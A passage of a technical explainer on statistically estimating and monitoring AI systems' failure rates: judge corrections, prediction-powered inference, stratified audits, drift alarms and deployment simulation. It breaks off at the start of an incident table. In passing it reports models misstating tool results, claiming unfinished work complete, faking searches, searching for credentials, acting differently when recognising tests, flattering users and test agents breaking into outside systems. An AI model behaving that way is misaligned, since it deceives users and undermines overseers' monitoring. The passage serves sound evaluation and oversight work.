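| 93% | 80% | −0.7% |
| 94% | 80% | 0.7% |
| 95% | 80% | 2.0% |
| 96% | 80% | 3.3% |
| 95% | 70% | 2.3% |
| 95% | 90% | 1.8% |

A one-percentage-point error in specificity lowers or raises the estimate by two-thirds, while a ten-point error in sensitivity changes it much less. Assuming a specificity of 93% produces a negative rate. Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, list negative estimates as one of the method's two main faults. The other is that it treats sensitivity and specificity as known, when in practice they are always estimates.

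Lee and colleagues include that uncertainty in the margin of error. If the detector has judged $n$ answers, and staff have estimated its errors from $m_0$ sound and $m_1$ hallucinated answers, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

$$\frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\dfrac{c(1-c)}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\dfrac{s(1-s)}{m_1}}{(s+c-1)^2}.$$

If staff have labelled 1,000 sound answers and 100 hallucinated ones, the 95% interval for the rate runs from about 0.2% to 3.8%. The estimate of specificity, which comes from the sound answers, accounts for 97% of this uncertainty, and the detector's 100,000 verdicts account for only about 1%. Labelling more sound answers would therefore narrow the interval, while running the detector on more traffic would barely change it.

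### Why a good AUROC doesn't prevent this

AUROC summarises how well a detector ranks answers across all possible thresholds, while a corrected rate depends on the detector's errors at the one threshold in use. A detector with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity at that threshold has an excellent AUROC of about 0.96 if its scores follow bell curves of equal width for sound and hallucinated answers.

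Now suppose a change in the agent's writing style slightly raises the scores of sound answers, so specificity falls to 94%. AUROC drops only from 0.961 to 0.955, which few people would notice. But the detector now flags 7.5% of answers. An operator who still assumes a specificity of 95% will report a hallucination rate of 3.3%, although the true rate is still 2%.

### Why staff must read unflagged answers too

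As with refused and allowed requests, reviewers need random samples of both flagged and unflagged answers. Flagged answers alone can show the detector's precision but not its sensitivity.

Suppose staff read 650 randomly chosen flagged answers and find 160 hallucinations, then read 1,000 randomly chosen unflagged answers and find four. Each flagged answer in the sample represents ten in the day's traffic, and each unflagged answer represents 93.5. The detector therefore caught about 1,600 hallucinations that day and missed about 374, so its sensitivity is 81%. The same calculation for sound answers gives a specificity of 95%.

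Without the scaling, the detector appears to have caught 160 of 164 hallucinations, a sensitivity of 98%, and to have a specificity of only 67%. Both figures are wrong because flagged answers make up a much larger share of the sample than of ordinary traffic.

The sensitivity estimate is still rough because it depends on just four missed hallucinations. The day's traffic could contain anywhere from about 100 to 950 misses, which would put sensitivity between 63% and 94%.

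These labels also give a direct estimate of the hallucination rate, which is 1,974 out of 100,000, or about 2.0%, with a margin of error of 0.4 percentage points. This method is called stratified sampling. The operator divides the traffic into groups, takes a random sample from each, and weights the results by group size. A simple random sample would need about 4,000 labels instead of 1,650 to be equally precise.

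Stratified sampling helps here because hallucinations occur in 25% of flagged answers but only 0.4% of unflagged ones. If the detector were no better than chance, both groups would have a rate of 2%, so separating them would not improve the estimate, and oversampling flagged answers would make it worse.

### Combining a few human labels with many machine labels

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) also combines human and machine labels, but it starts from a simple random sample. Staff label the sample, and the operator adjusts their result according to how the detector's flags in the sample compare with its flags in the rest of the traffic:

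$$\hat\theta = \bar y + \lambda\,(p_{\text{all}} - p_{\text{sample}})$$

Here $\bar y$ is the share of sampled answers that people marked as hallucinated, $p_{\text{sample}}$ is the share of the same answers that the detector flagged, and $p_{\text{all}}$ is the flagged share in the unlabelled traffic. If $\lambda$ is 0, the machine labels have no effect. The original method, from *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), uses $\lambda = 1$. In all of that paper's applications, intervals that treated machine predictions as the truth missed the true value. In *PPI++*, Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023) choose $\lambda$ to make the estimate as precise as possible.

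Suppose staff label 2,000 random answers and mark 43 as hallucinated, or 2.15%. The detector flags 140 of the 2,000, or 7.0%, compared with 6.5% of the rest of the traffic. The sample therefore probably contains slightly too many hallucinations, so the estimate should be lowered. With $\lambda = 1$, it falls by the full 0.5 percentage points to 1.65%. That is too much, since only about a quarter of flags are correct. For this detector, the estimate is most precise with $\lambda$ at about 0.24, which gives 2.03%.

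*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that, for any fixed $\lambda$, the estimate is unbiased even if the detector is biased. A poor detector does make the estimate less precise. The method requires a random sample from the same traffic.

How many labels the company has to pay for depends heavily on the method. The label counts below would give a 95% margin of error of half a percentage point around the agent's 2% rate. They follow from the standard variance formulas, assuming perfect human labels and unlimited machine verdicts.

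| Method | Human labels needed |
|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen, with the detector's errors estimated from a random sample | 13,600 |
| PPI with $\lambda = 1$ | 7,800 |
| Human labels alone | 3,000 |
| PPI with $\lambda = 0.24$ | 2,500 |
| Stratified sampling by flag, with the best split | 1,200 |

Two of the methods need more labels than estimating the rate without the detector. When hallucinations are rare, false alarms add so much noise that correcting for them takes more labels than the machine verdicts save. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) warns that people who treat machine predictions as human labels when planning a study will underestimate how large a sample they need.

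Tests on real data also show that the Rogan-Gladen correction is imprecise. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) took votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers. They estimated how often one model won, using human votes for only 10% of the comparisons (about 40 to 50 votes) and an LLM judge for the rest. On a scale from 0 to 1, the 90% intervals were 0.76 to 0.96 wide with Rogan-Gladen, which makes them almost useless, and 0.27 to 0.30 wide with tuned PPI.

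Lee and colleagues also compared the Rogan-Gladen correction with using human labels alone. On Chatbot Arena, none of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough to make the correction more precise than human labels alone, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

One important advantage of the Rogan-Gladen correction is that an operator may be able to reuse old labels. Suppose the hallucination rate rises from 2% to 6% while the detector's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. The detector now flags 9.5% of answers, and Rogan-Gladen correctly gives 6%. With labels from before the rise, PPI gives 5.0% if $\lambda$ is 1 and only 2.7% if $\lambda$ is 0.24, because the estimate then relies heavily on the old human result. Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan-Gladen for this reason. An operator who can get fresh random labels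 is probably better off with tuned PPI or stratified sampling.

### Estimating the rate of very rare violations

If staff check 3,000 random actions and find no violations, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.1%. At a rate of $\theta$, the chance of finding no violations in $n$ independent checks is $(1-\theta)^n$. The upper 95% limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%, which is about $3/n$ for small rates. If an agent handles 100,000 requests a day with one action each, a rate of 0.1% would mean 100 violations a day. To show that the rate is below one in 100,000, staff would need to check about 300,000 actions and find no violations.

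This calculation assumes that the checks catch every violation. If reviewers recognise only 80% of them, the limit after 3,000 clean checks rises to 0.125%. Violations that leave no sign in the material reviewers read could be much more common than either figure.

An operator can find more violations with the same number of checks by sampling risky cases more often. At Pinterest, an item's chance of selection depends on how many people saw it and on a risk score from another model. Every item with a view has some chance of selection. When calculating the rate, Pinterest weights each item by the inverse of that chance, so an item ten times as likely to be sampled counts a tenth as much. Across three policy areas, Dobi and colleagues found 6 to 11 times as many violations this way as when they sampled by views alone.

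The risk score doesn't have to be accurate for the estimate to be unbiased. In a simulation, making the score much worse widened the confidence interval by 63% but introduced almost no bias. Relying on the score too heavily is riskier. Moderate reliance narrowed the interval by 46%, but the heaviest reliance produced an interval 2.9 times as wide as the moderate one. If staff find a violation in an item that had a very low chance of selection, its large weight can dominate the result.

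The refund agent's operator could use the same method to check large refunds and unusual tool calls more often. But if staff never check refunds under £10, the result won't cover those refunds, however many large ones staff read.

*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) presents another method for testing a model before release. It samples outputs from a setting that makes failures more common, then adjusts the result. From one batch of 1,024 labelled outputs, it estimates failure rates as low as a few in 100,000. Ordinary sampling with the same number of labels found no failures for most of the rates studied. The estimate can still be badly wrong when a single rare failure has most of the weight in the calculation.

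In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample from the original model but repeatedly shift sampling towards unfinished outputs that look likely to end in failure. They identify these outputs from the model's internal states, so an operator can't use the method through an ordinary closed API. Neither method measures how often customers ask the questions that cause failures, so neither can replace a random sample of live traffic.

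### When the judge's errors depend on the topic

The Rogan-Gladen correction uses one sensitivity and one specificity, but a detector may be less accurate on some subjects than on others. Suppose the refund agent's detector has a specificity of 97% on questions about deliveries and 87% on questions about warranties. If warranties make up 20% of traffic, its overall specificity is 95%. If a product recall raises their share to 40%, overall specificity falls to 93%.

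Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, derive the bias that results from using old error rates:

$$B = \frac{\theta\,(s_{\text{new}} - s_{\text{old}}) + (1-\theta)(c_{\text{old}} - c_{\text{new}})}{s_{\text{old}} + c_{\text{old}} - 1}.$$

With a true rate of 2% and an unchanged sensitivity, this gives an error of $0.98 \times 0.02 / 0.75$, or about 2.6 percentage points. The operator would report 4.6% and might conclude that hallucinations had more than doubled, although only the customers' questions had changed.

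When a judge assesses agents, its accuracy may depend as much on the length of a run as on its subject. In an earlier analysis cited by Ameur and colleagues, three LLM judges assessing web agents recognised 84% to 88% of successful runs among the shortest third, but only 18% to 48% among the longest. Longer tasks may also be harder in other ways, so length may not be the cause. Still, a judge that an operator has tested on short refund requests could do much worse on a long warranty dispute.

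In a partly simulated test with four agents, Ameur and colleagues found that a single correction was wrong by up to 24.5 percentage points. Its 95% intervals contained the true success rate only 1.6% of the time, and it never ranked all four agents correctly in 250 attempts. Because they designed the test to make the judge's errors vary between runs, the results show how badly the correction can fail but not how often.

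Estimating the judge's errors separately for each kind of run would solve the problem in principle, but it takes a great many labels. Ameur and colleagues divided runs into 48 groups by length, task type and number of tool calls. With 600 labels, only 21% of the agents' runs fell into groups with enough examples of both success and failure. With 4,800 labels, 80% did, but the average error was still 7.7 points.

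A random human audit of 12% of runs kept the average error to about two points. The operator sets each run's chance of an audit in advance and uses those chances to weight the results, much as Pinterest does. The estimate doesn't depend on the judge's error rates being stable, so it is unbiased even if they differ by topic. Ameur and colleagues therefore recommend random audits as the default for anyone who can pay for human labels.

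*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) describes a method meant to get more from a small number of labels. It estimates the failure rate and the judge's error rates together, but limits the error rates to a range that the labelled examples make plausible. A version that does this separately for different levels of the judge's confidence reduced the mean squared error by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative, with the largest gains when labels were scarce. If the limits are wrong, the estimates will be somewhat biased.

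### When the judge makes the same mistakes as the model

A judge's accuracy can also depend on which model it assesses. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, partly because a judge accepts a wrong answer if it would have given the same one. They underrated more accurate models. If the refund agent and its judge would both wrongly answer that refunds take five days, the judge may approve the mistake every time. Its sensitivity will be lowest for the errors they share.

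An operator who replaces the agent's model therefore can't assume that the judge's old error rates still apply. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. Gemma was actually more accurate by 4.8 percentage points. These are the estimates with Mistral Large as the judge:

| Method | Gemma's estimated lead over Qwen | 95% interval |
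|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, same error rates for both models | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Tuned PPI, separate labels | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The judge was much better at assessing Qwen than Gemma. Its value of $s+c-1$, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one, was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma. Applying the same correction to both models made a wrong result far worse, and the confidence interval made it look certain. PPI did identify the better model, but it exaggerated the difference.

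Fiedler recommends publishing the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each model, with confidence intervals, before anyone relies on a corrected comparison. But acceptable values don't guarantee an accurate comparison. In mathematics, the two models were almost equally accurate and the judge's scores for them showed no clear difference, yet the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind.

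Adding more judges helps less than the number of votes suggests. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were wrong together on 5.1% of items, when independent errors would have produced less than one such item in the whole test. If each pair of $k$ judges has an error correlation of $\rho$, the panel is worth about

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent votes. With nine judges and an average correlation of 0.39, that comes to 2.2. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured a lower average correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which would make them worth about 3.5 votes. The correlation was stronger among the most accurate frontier judges, even when they came from different companies. In up to 28% of comparisons, one system seemed significantly better only because the analysis ignored the judges' shared errors.

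Some statistical methods estimate the accuracy of three judges from their agreement alone, without human labels. They work if the judges' errors are independent. Ameur and colleagues made the errors increasingly alike in a simulation, and the average error of one such method grew from 0.9 to 3.4 points. A random human audit of 10% of runs kept the error below one point throughout.

### When human labellers disagree

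All these corrections assume human labels are correct, but reviewers make mistakes too, and their false alarms distort the rate most when hallucinations are rare. If reviewers missed 10% of the refund agent's hallucinations and wrongly marked 1% of its sound answers as hallucinations, they would report a rate of 2.8% instead of 2%. PPI would reproduce that error no matter how many answers they labelled.

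Agreement between an LLM judge and a person is also hard to interpret without knowing how well people agree with each other. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) classified how models respond when users disagree with them. The kappa was 0.52 between an LLM judge and an expert and 0.54 between two experts, so the judge's low score probably reflects how hard the categories were to apply more than a weakness specific to the judge.

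In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), an LLM judge gave the same verdict on repeated attempts 86% of the time, but different judges agreed with each other only 76% of the time. A judge that repeats its verdicts can therefore look reliable even though another judge would have produced a different rate. The paper compares these figures with earlier studies in which people agreed on 66% to 81% of comparisons between answers.

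Sometimes two labellers disagree and both are right. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) points out that an item can have several defensible ratings, even for factual accuracy, because people can interpret the instructions differently. If the policy says that refunds take "up to fifteen days" and the agent writes "about two weeks", one labeller might accept the answer and another might not.

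The company could measure the effect by having two people label the same sample. If they agree that 30 of 2,000 answers are hallucinations and disagree about another 20, the rate is between 1.5% and 2.5%, depending on how the company settles the disputed cases. This range is separate from sampling error, and labeling more answers won't narrow it unless the labeling instructions improve.

Outright mistakes take less work to fix. The reviewers who produced the 2.8% rate would mark about 56 answers in a sample of 2,000 as hallucinated, roughly 20 of them wrongly. A second careful reading of those 56 would remove most of the false alarms and bring the estimate down to about 1.8%.

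## When does a change in a rate mean that the system's behaviour has changed?

Suppose the refund agent refused 2.9% of requests last month and 4.8% this month. The agent may have become stricter, but a rate can move for at least seven reasons:

| What changed | Example |
|---|---|
| Model | The provider replaces it with a newer version |
| System prompt (the company's standing instructions) | Somebody adds a line urging caution |
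| Documents | A new product guide warns against giving medical advice |
| Policy | The company forbids advice about medication |
| Detector | A new classifier counts "please ask your doctor" as a refusal |
| Users | More customers ask medical questions |
| Chance | This month's sample happens to contain more refusals |

Operators can log their own changes with each decision, but they may not learn what the model's provider has changed. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined what nine providers disclose. All nine offer dated or numbered model names, but only two publish a list of which version a general name such as "gpt-5" currently refers to. DeepSeek has replaced the model behind the name `deepseek-chat` more than once since introducing that name in May 2024. Even if an operator asks for a fixed version, the provider can change a safety classifier or the way it routes requests.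 One name can also cover two versions at once. According to OpenAI's safety report *GPT-5.6* (2026), ChatGPT switched to a new GPT-5.6 Sol in August 2026 while Codex kept the July version.

Chance affects the measured rate much more in a small sample than in a full count. If the true refusal rate is 2.9%, the rate measured across 100,000 independent requests will usually be within 0.1 percentage points of it, while the rate in a sample of 200 can be off by two points. So chance could explain a rise to 4.8% in the sample but not in the full count. In practice, full counts vary somewhat more because requests aren't fully independent, for example when one customer repeats a refused question.

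### When only the questions change

Suppose the company starts selling blood-pressure monitors. The agent refuses 20% of medical questions and 1% of other requests. If medical questions make up 10% of traffic, the overall refusal rate is

$$0.10 \times 20\% + 0.90 \times 1\% = 2.9\%.$$

If their share rises to 20%, the overall rate becomes

$$0.20 \times 20\% + 0.80 \times 1\% = 4.8\%.$$

The agent treats each kind of question exactly as before, and only the case mix (the proportions in which different kinds of request arrive) has changed. To remove this effect, the operator can standardise the rate to a fixed mix:

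$$R_{\text{std}} = \sum_k w_k\, r_k$$

Here $r_k$ is this month's refusal rate in category $k$, and $w_k$ is that category's share of traffic in a reference month.

| Month | Medical share | Medical questions refused | Raw rate | Standardised rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 10% | 20% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| More medical questions | 20% | 20% | 4.8% | 2.9% |
| Fewer medical questions, stricter agent | 5% | 39% | 2.9% | 4.8% |
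| More medical questions, stricter agent | 20% | 25% | 5.8% | 3.4% |

In the third row, the agent is almost twice as likely as before to refuse a medical question, but the raw rate doesn't change because medical questions' share of traffic has halved. An operator who watched only the raw rate would miss the change in behaviour.

A standardised rate is only as reliable as its categories. A "medical" category might include questions about cuff sizes, which the agent always answers, and doses, which it always refuses. If a larger share of medical questions are about doses, the standardised refusal rate will rise even though the agent hasn't changed. Small categories also add noise. If only 50 medical questions arrive in a day, their refusal rate could be off by 11 points, which would move the standardised total by 1.1 points. Changing the classifier that assigns the categories can also change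 the standardised rate.

### Catching a small rise that lasts

A daily limit catches sudden jumps but can miss a small, lasting increase. A CUSUM (cumulative sum) alarm, a method from industrial quality control, adds up the daily excess over the usual rate:

$$S_t = \max(0,\ S_{t-1} + x_t - b - k)$$

Here $x_t$ is the day's rate, $b$ is the baseline and $k$ is an allowance for ordinary variation. The alarm goes off when the total $S_t$ passes a threshold. Suppose the baseline is 2.9%, the allowance is 0.5 percentage points and the threshold is 2 percentage points.

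| Day | Refusal rate | Rate minus 3.4 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | −0.4 | 0 |
| 2 | 3.9% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 4.0% | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 4.1% | 0.7 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 4.2% | 0.8 | 2.6 |

The alarm goes off on day five, although no single day's rate would have exceeded a limit of, say, 4.9%. The total can't fall below zero, so a month of low rates doesn't delay the alarm when the rate later rises.

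The allowance and threshold determine how sensitive the alarm is. A steady rate of 3.3% would never set it off, because it stays below 3.4%. A smaller allowance would catch that increase but also cause more false alarms. The operator needs a second running total for decreases, since a broken output filter would lower the block rate.

An alarm doesn't show why the rate rose. If the agent still refused 20% of medical questions and 1% of the rest, a rise in the medical share from 10.5% to 16.8% over the five days would produce the same starting and ending rates. CUSUM applied to the standardised rate would not raise an alarm in this case.

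### False alarms from 40 counters

Operators usually watch many categories at once. If each of 40 counters has a 1% chance of a false alarm on any day, they will produce about 12 false alarms in 30 days ($40 \times 30 \times 0.01$). If the counters are independent, at least one will give a false alarm on about a third of days.

To cut this to one false alarm a month, the operator would have to lower each counter's daily false-alarm rate to about 0.08%. For counts that follow a bell curve, that means raising the limit from 2.3 to 3.1 standard deviations above normal, so a real change would have to be about a third larger to reach it. The operator could instead keep the sensitive limit but investigate only if the same counter also exceeds it the next day. If the two days are independent, this gives about one false alarm every eight months. It also delays detection by a day, which may be acceptable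 for refusals about kettles but not for large unauthorised refunds.

Combining all the counters into one score would also reduce false alarms, but it can hide real changes. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) trained two small open models on harmful advice to change their behaviour. In a preliminary test of seven kinds of behaviour, the overall score didn't change, although self-interest and acceptance of human oversight clearly shifted.

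### Fixed test requests and frozen detectors

To help find the cause of a change, the operator can also send the system the same test requests every day, so that changes in customers' questions can't affect the result. Another option is to have the detector rescore a stored set of old answers. Because their text never changes, any lasting shift in the verdicts must come from the detector.

| What changed | Rate in live traffic | Rate on fixed test requests | Verdicts on old answers |
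|---|---|---|---|
| Users' questions | Moves | Steady | Steady |
| Model, system prompt, documents or policy | Moves | Moves | Steady |
| Detector | Moves | Moves | Moves |

The table applies only if the test requests and old answers cover the topic where the change happened. If the detector is a language model behind an API, the operator should also request a fixed version. When the operator replaces a detector, it can run both versions on the same answers for a week. If the old one flags 6.5% of them and the new one 5.0%, the replacement accounts for a 1.5-point drop on the dashboard.

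A frozen judge's biases only partly cancel out when results from before and after a change are compared. Kaplan argues that they do cancel, so the judge doesn't have to be perfect. But when the refund agent's hallucination rate doubled from 2% to 4% in the earlier example, the flagged rate rose by 1.5 points. Most of the false alarms cancelled, but the measured increase was only three-quarters of the real one. Even that requires the judge to be equally accurate before and after the change, and Fiedler's comparison of Gemma and Qwen showed that a judge can be much better at assessing one model than another.

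To separate the model from the system prompt, the operator has to change one at a time. *AI Assurance* (2026) considers a simultaneous change the riskiest kind of update and recommends isolating the two before testing them together. Suppose the company changes both, and the number of refusals among 200 permitted test requests rises from 6 to 20. It can then test the two missing combinations:

| | Old system prompt | New system prompt |
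|---|---|---|
| Old model | 6 refusals | 8 refusals |
| New model | 7 refusals | 20 refusals |

Neither change had much effect alone, so the likely cause is how the new model responds to the new instructions. The company could rewrite the instructions instead of giving up the new model. It can test the two changes separately only while the provider still offers the old model.

*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes running such tests before adopting an update and automatically blocking any update that fails. One problem it describes is a provider's silent update that makes a system refuse requests it used to accept. Tests before adoption can't prevent that, so *AI Assurance* recommends running them continuously.

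### How much do answers change when nothing has changed?

A refusal rate can stay the same even if the system treats many individual requests differently. *RADE* (2026) measures this with the share of requests whose outcome changes between versions $t$ and $t+1$:

$$D_{t,t+1} = \Pr\bigl[g_t(x) \neq g_{t+1}(x)\bigr]$$

where $g_t(x)$ is the type of outcome that version $t$ gives request $x$, such as an answer or an abstention. Suppose an update makes the agent refuse 12 of 200 test requests that it used to accept, and accept 12 that it used to refuse. The refusal rate doesn't change, but $D$ is 12%. The measure can't show whether the changes are improvements. It also misses an answer that changes from "fifteen days" to "five days", since both outcomes are answers.

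Even an unchanged model will respond differently to some requests when they are repeated. Kaplan cites a study by Chen, Zaharia and Zou in which the same versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave different answers to 2.8% and 7.0% of repeated questions, respectively. The operator therefore needs a null test, which runs the old version twice on the same requests. If the two runs differ on 5% of requests, a 6% difference between the old and new versions is weak evidence of a change.

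In Kaplan's experiments, most of the noise came from variation in the model's answers rather than from the judge, so adding questions improved precision more than a better judge would have. Different wordings of the same question don't count as separate questions, because their answers tend to change together. Kaplan used six wordings of most questions but treated each group of six as one unit when calculating uncertainty.

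The results also depended on whether the model reasoned before answering. Kaplan trained Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice and varied how much of it was subtly harmful. Without reasoning, the model's answers got steadily worse as the harmful share increased, but with reasoning they looked no worse than those of a model trained only on correct advice until more than three-quarters of the training advice was harmful. A company that shortens its agent's reasoning to save money should therefore rerun its fixed test requests at the new setting. The experiment used two small models and deliberate training, so it doesn't show how often ordinary updates have this effect.

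If the operator only wants to know whether the provider has changed the model, the style of its answers may be enough. *You've Changed* (2025) compares features such as word count and the share of long words in answers to a fixed set of prompts. It uses a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

$$D_{\text{KS}} = \max_z \bigl|F_{\text{old}}(z) - F_{\text{new}}(z)\bigr|$$

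Suppose the gap is largest at 80 words, where 60% of old answers and 45% of new ones are that length or shorter. With 200 independent answers from each period, a gap this large, 15 percentage points, would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. The test distinguished between the models in the study, but the researchers left a closer look at chat models for later work. A change in style also doesn't mean the answers are less accurate.

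A rate can drop in fixed tests without a measured change in live traffic. In difficult simulated conversations about self-harm, 90.1% of replies from the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol followed OpenAI's policy, compared with 96.7% for the previous ChatGPT model. The drop was statistically significant, but OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable responses in experiments with real users. The tests may have covered situations that are rare in practice, or the online experiments may have failed to detect the problem. OpenAI planned to investigate the difference after launch.

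### Replaying past conversations with a new model

Test requests cover only situations that somebody thought to include. Deployment simulation, the method behind OpenAI's forecasts of hallucination rates, uses past conversations instead. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, set out the procedure:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the old model and cut each one off after a user's message.
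2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Fix the instructions for an automatic grader in each category and measure how often the misbehaviour occurs.
5. After release, run the same graders on real traffic and compare the rates with the forecasts.

Running the old model through the same procedure allows the team to separate several causes:

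| Comparison | What the difference shows |
|---|---|
| New and old models, both replaying the old conversations | The effect of the model |
| Old model in the simulation and in real use | Errors in the simulation |
| New model replaying old conversations and replaying its own | The effect of changes in the conversations |

Simply comparing live rates before and after a release is less reliable. Williams and colleagues found that, for the typical category, rates varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next. Some of the weekly variation may have come from updates to the system prompt rather than from users.

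The team tested the method on about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5-series releases. In 13 cases, the rate of a kind of prohibited content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, compared with 7 for tests that used deliberately difficult prompts. For GPT-5.4, however, the simulation was no more accurate overall than assuming that rates would stay the same, and it was closer to the real rate in only 11 of 20 categories.

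The forecasts for hallucinations and false claims about tools were mixed. The table shows cases per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Claiming unfinished work was complete | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while pretending to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

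The simulation predicted the threefold rise in false claims about tools almost exactly. But it predicted that fabricated facts would fall by half, and they rose by a fifth. The team made these forecasts after GPT-5.4's release but before looking at the results. The biggest error was for calculator use, where the real rate was 21 times the forecast. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated environment and the real one. With a perfect copy of the environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

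Comparing one simulation with another can remove some of this error. For harassment, the simulated rates were 37.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4, a drop of 3%. The real rates were 56.0 and 63.4. Comparing GPT-5.4's simulated rate with GPT-5.2's real rate would have suggested a 35% drop, when the real rate rose slightly.

### What OpenAI forecast for GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI used the method before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol and forecast 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 turns, far below GPT-5.4's 63.4. The two figures may not measure the same thing, because OpenAI had changed its simulation pipeline significantly since its forecasts for GPT-5.5. The changes also meant that OpenAI couldn't fairly check its GPT-5.5 forecasts against what happened after release.

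OpenAI tested how realistic the simulation was by replaying GPT-5.5's conversations with GPT-5.5 itself. The simulated rates of prohibited content differed from the real ones by a median factor of 1.2. With an error of that size, the forecast for a real rate of 10 per 100,000 would be about 8 or 12.

OpenAI expected Sol to produce about as much prohibited content overall as GPT-5.5. Only two categories changed significantly. Prohibited sexual content rose from 0.05% to 0.07% of turns, and unsafe mental health responses fell from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI accepted a 10% chance of a false positive in each category and didn't correct for the number of categories. If it tested the same 11 kinds of prohibited content as in the research paper, it could expect about one significant result by chance.

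The increase in sexual content may still be real. If each simulation had 100,000 turns, the counts would be 50 and 70. That difference would pass OpenAI's test but not a version corrected for testing 11 categories. OpenAI could check the result by replaying a fresh sample of conversations and testing only the two categories that had changed.

### Comparing Astra and Sol on the same coding tasks

Replaying an agent's work is harder because the new model may call tools that the old one didn't. Letting it use the real tools could also cause the harm the test is meant to predict. OpenAI has another language model write the tool results instead. This simulator can consult the original run, a copy of the code from that time, records of past tool calls and read-only versions of online services. In an early test by Williams and colleagues, a judge mistook 11.6% of simulated runs for the real one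 without these aids and 49.5% with them, where 50% would mean the judge couldn't tell them apart.

For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its own staff's coding tasks with both Astra and Sol. The same monitor checked both models for actions that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
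| Higher-severity flags | 73 (0.135%) | 34 (0.063%) |
| Tasks with lower-severity flags | 19.46% | 13.62% |
| Runs in which the model's reasoning showed awareness of a test | 2.8% | 9.6% |

The drop in higher-severity flags is too large to be chance, since a simple 95% interval puts the reduction between about 30% and 70%. Both models received the same tasks, so a difference in tasks can't explain it either. But Sol was a fairly weak baseline, because OpenAI's earlier simulation had found that Sol took such actions more often than GPT-5.5 did. Although the total fell, Astra received more flags for searching for credentials, and an operator watching only the total would have missed that increase.

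Astra may also have behaved better because it more often recognised the test. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model's reasoning showed that it recognised the test, Astra still received 57% fewer higher-severity flags than Sol. That makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning. The monitor may also not have been equally accurate for both models, since Astra's reasoning is less useful to monitors than Sol's.

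### Limits of replaying conversations

Williams and colleagues also warn that old conversations may not resemble the ones users will have with a more capable model. A new tool, a news event or a change of season could alter what users ask. They recommend using the most recent conversations. This may reduce the mismatch, but it can't show how users will use a feature that doesn't exist yet. The method simulates only one reply at a time, so it may miss problems that develop as a user responds to the new model.

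Replaying conversations is also weak at detecting rare failures. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a practical limit of about one case in 200,000 messages. A smaller company has fewer conversations to replay, so it could detect only failures that are much more common.

Outside researchers usually lack access to private conversations, so Williams and colleagues tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The WildChat forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. They correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time. The refund agent's operator already has its own conversations and would probably get better forecasts from those, provided it replays them with simulated payments.

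## What have these signals caught in real deployments, and what have they missed?

Operators sometimes publish detailed accounts of failures, including what their monitoring recorded before anyone understood the problem. Three of the cases below affected models in public use. In the other two, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face (a company that hosts AI models and datasets) and Medicare (Australia's public health insurance scheme).

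| Case | Setting | What the company was watching | Who noticed first | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o flatters its users, April 2025 | Public use | Test scores and user ratings | Some expert testers, before release | OpenAI began a rollback four days after the rollout started |
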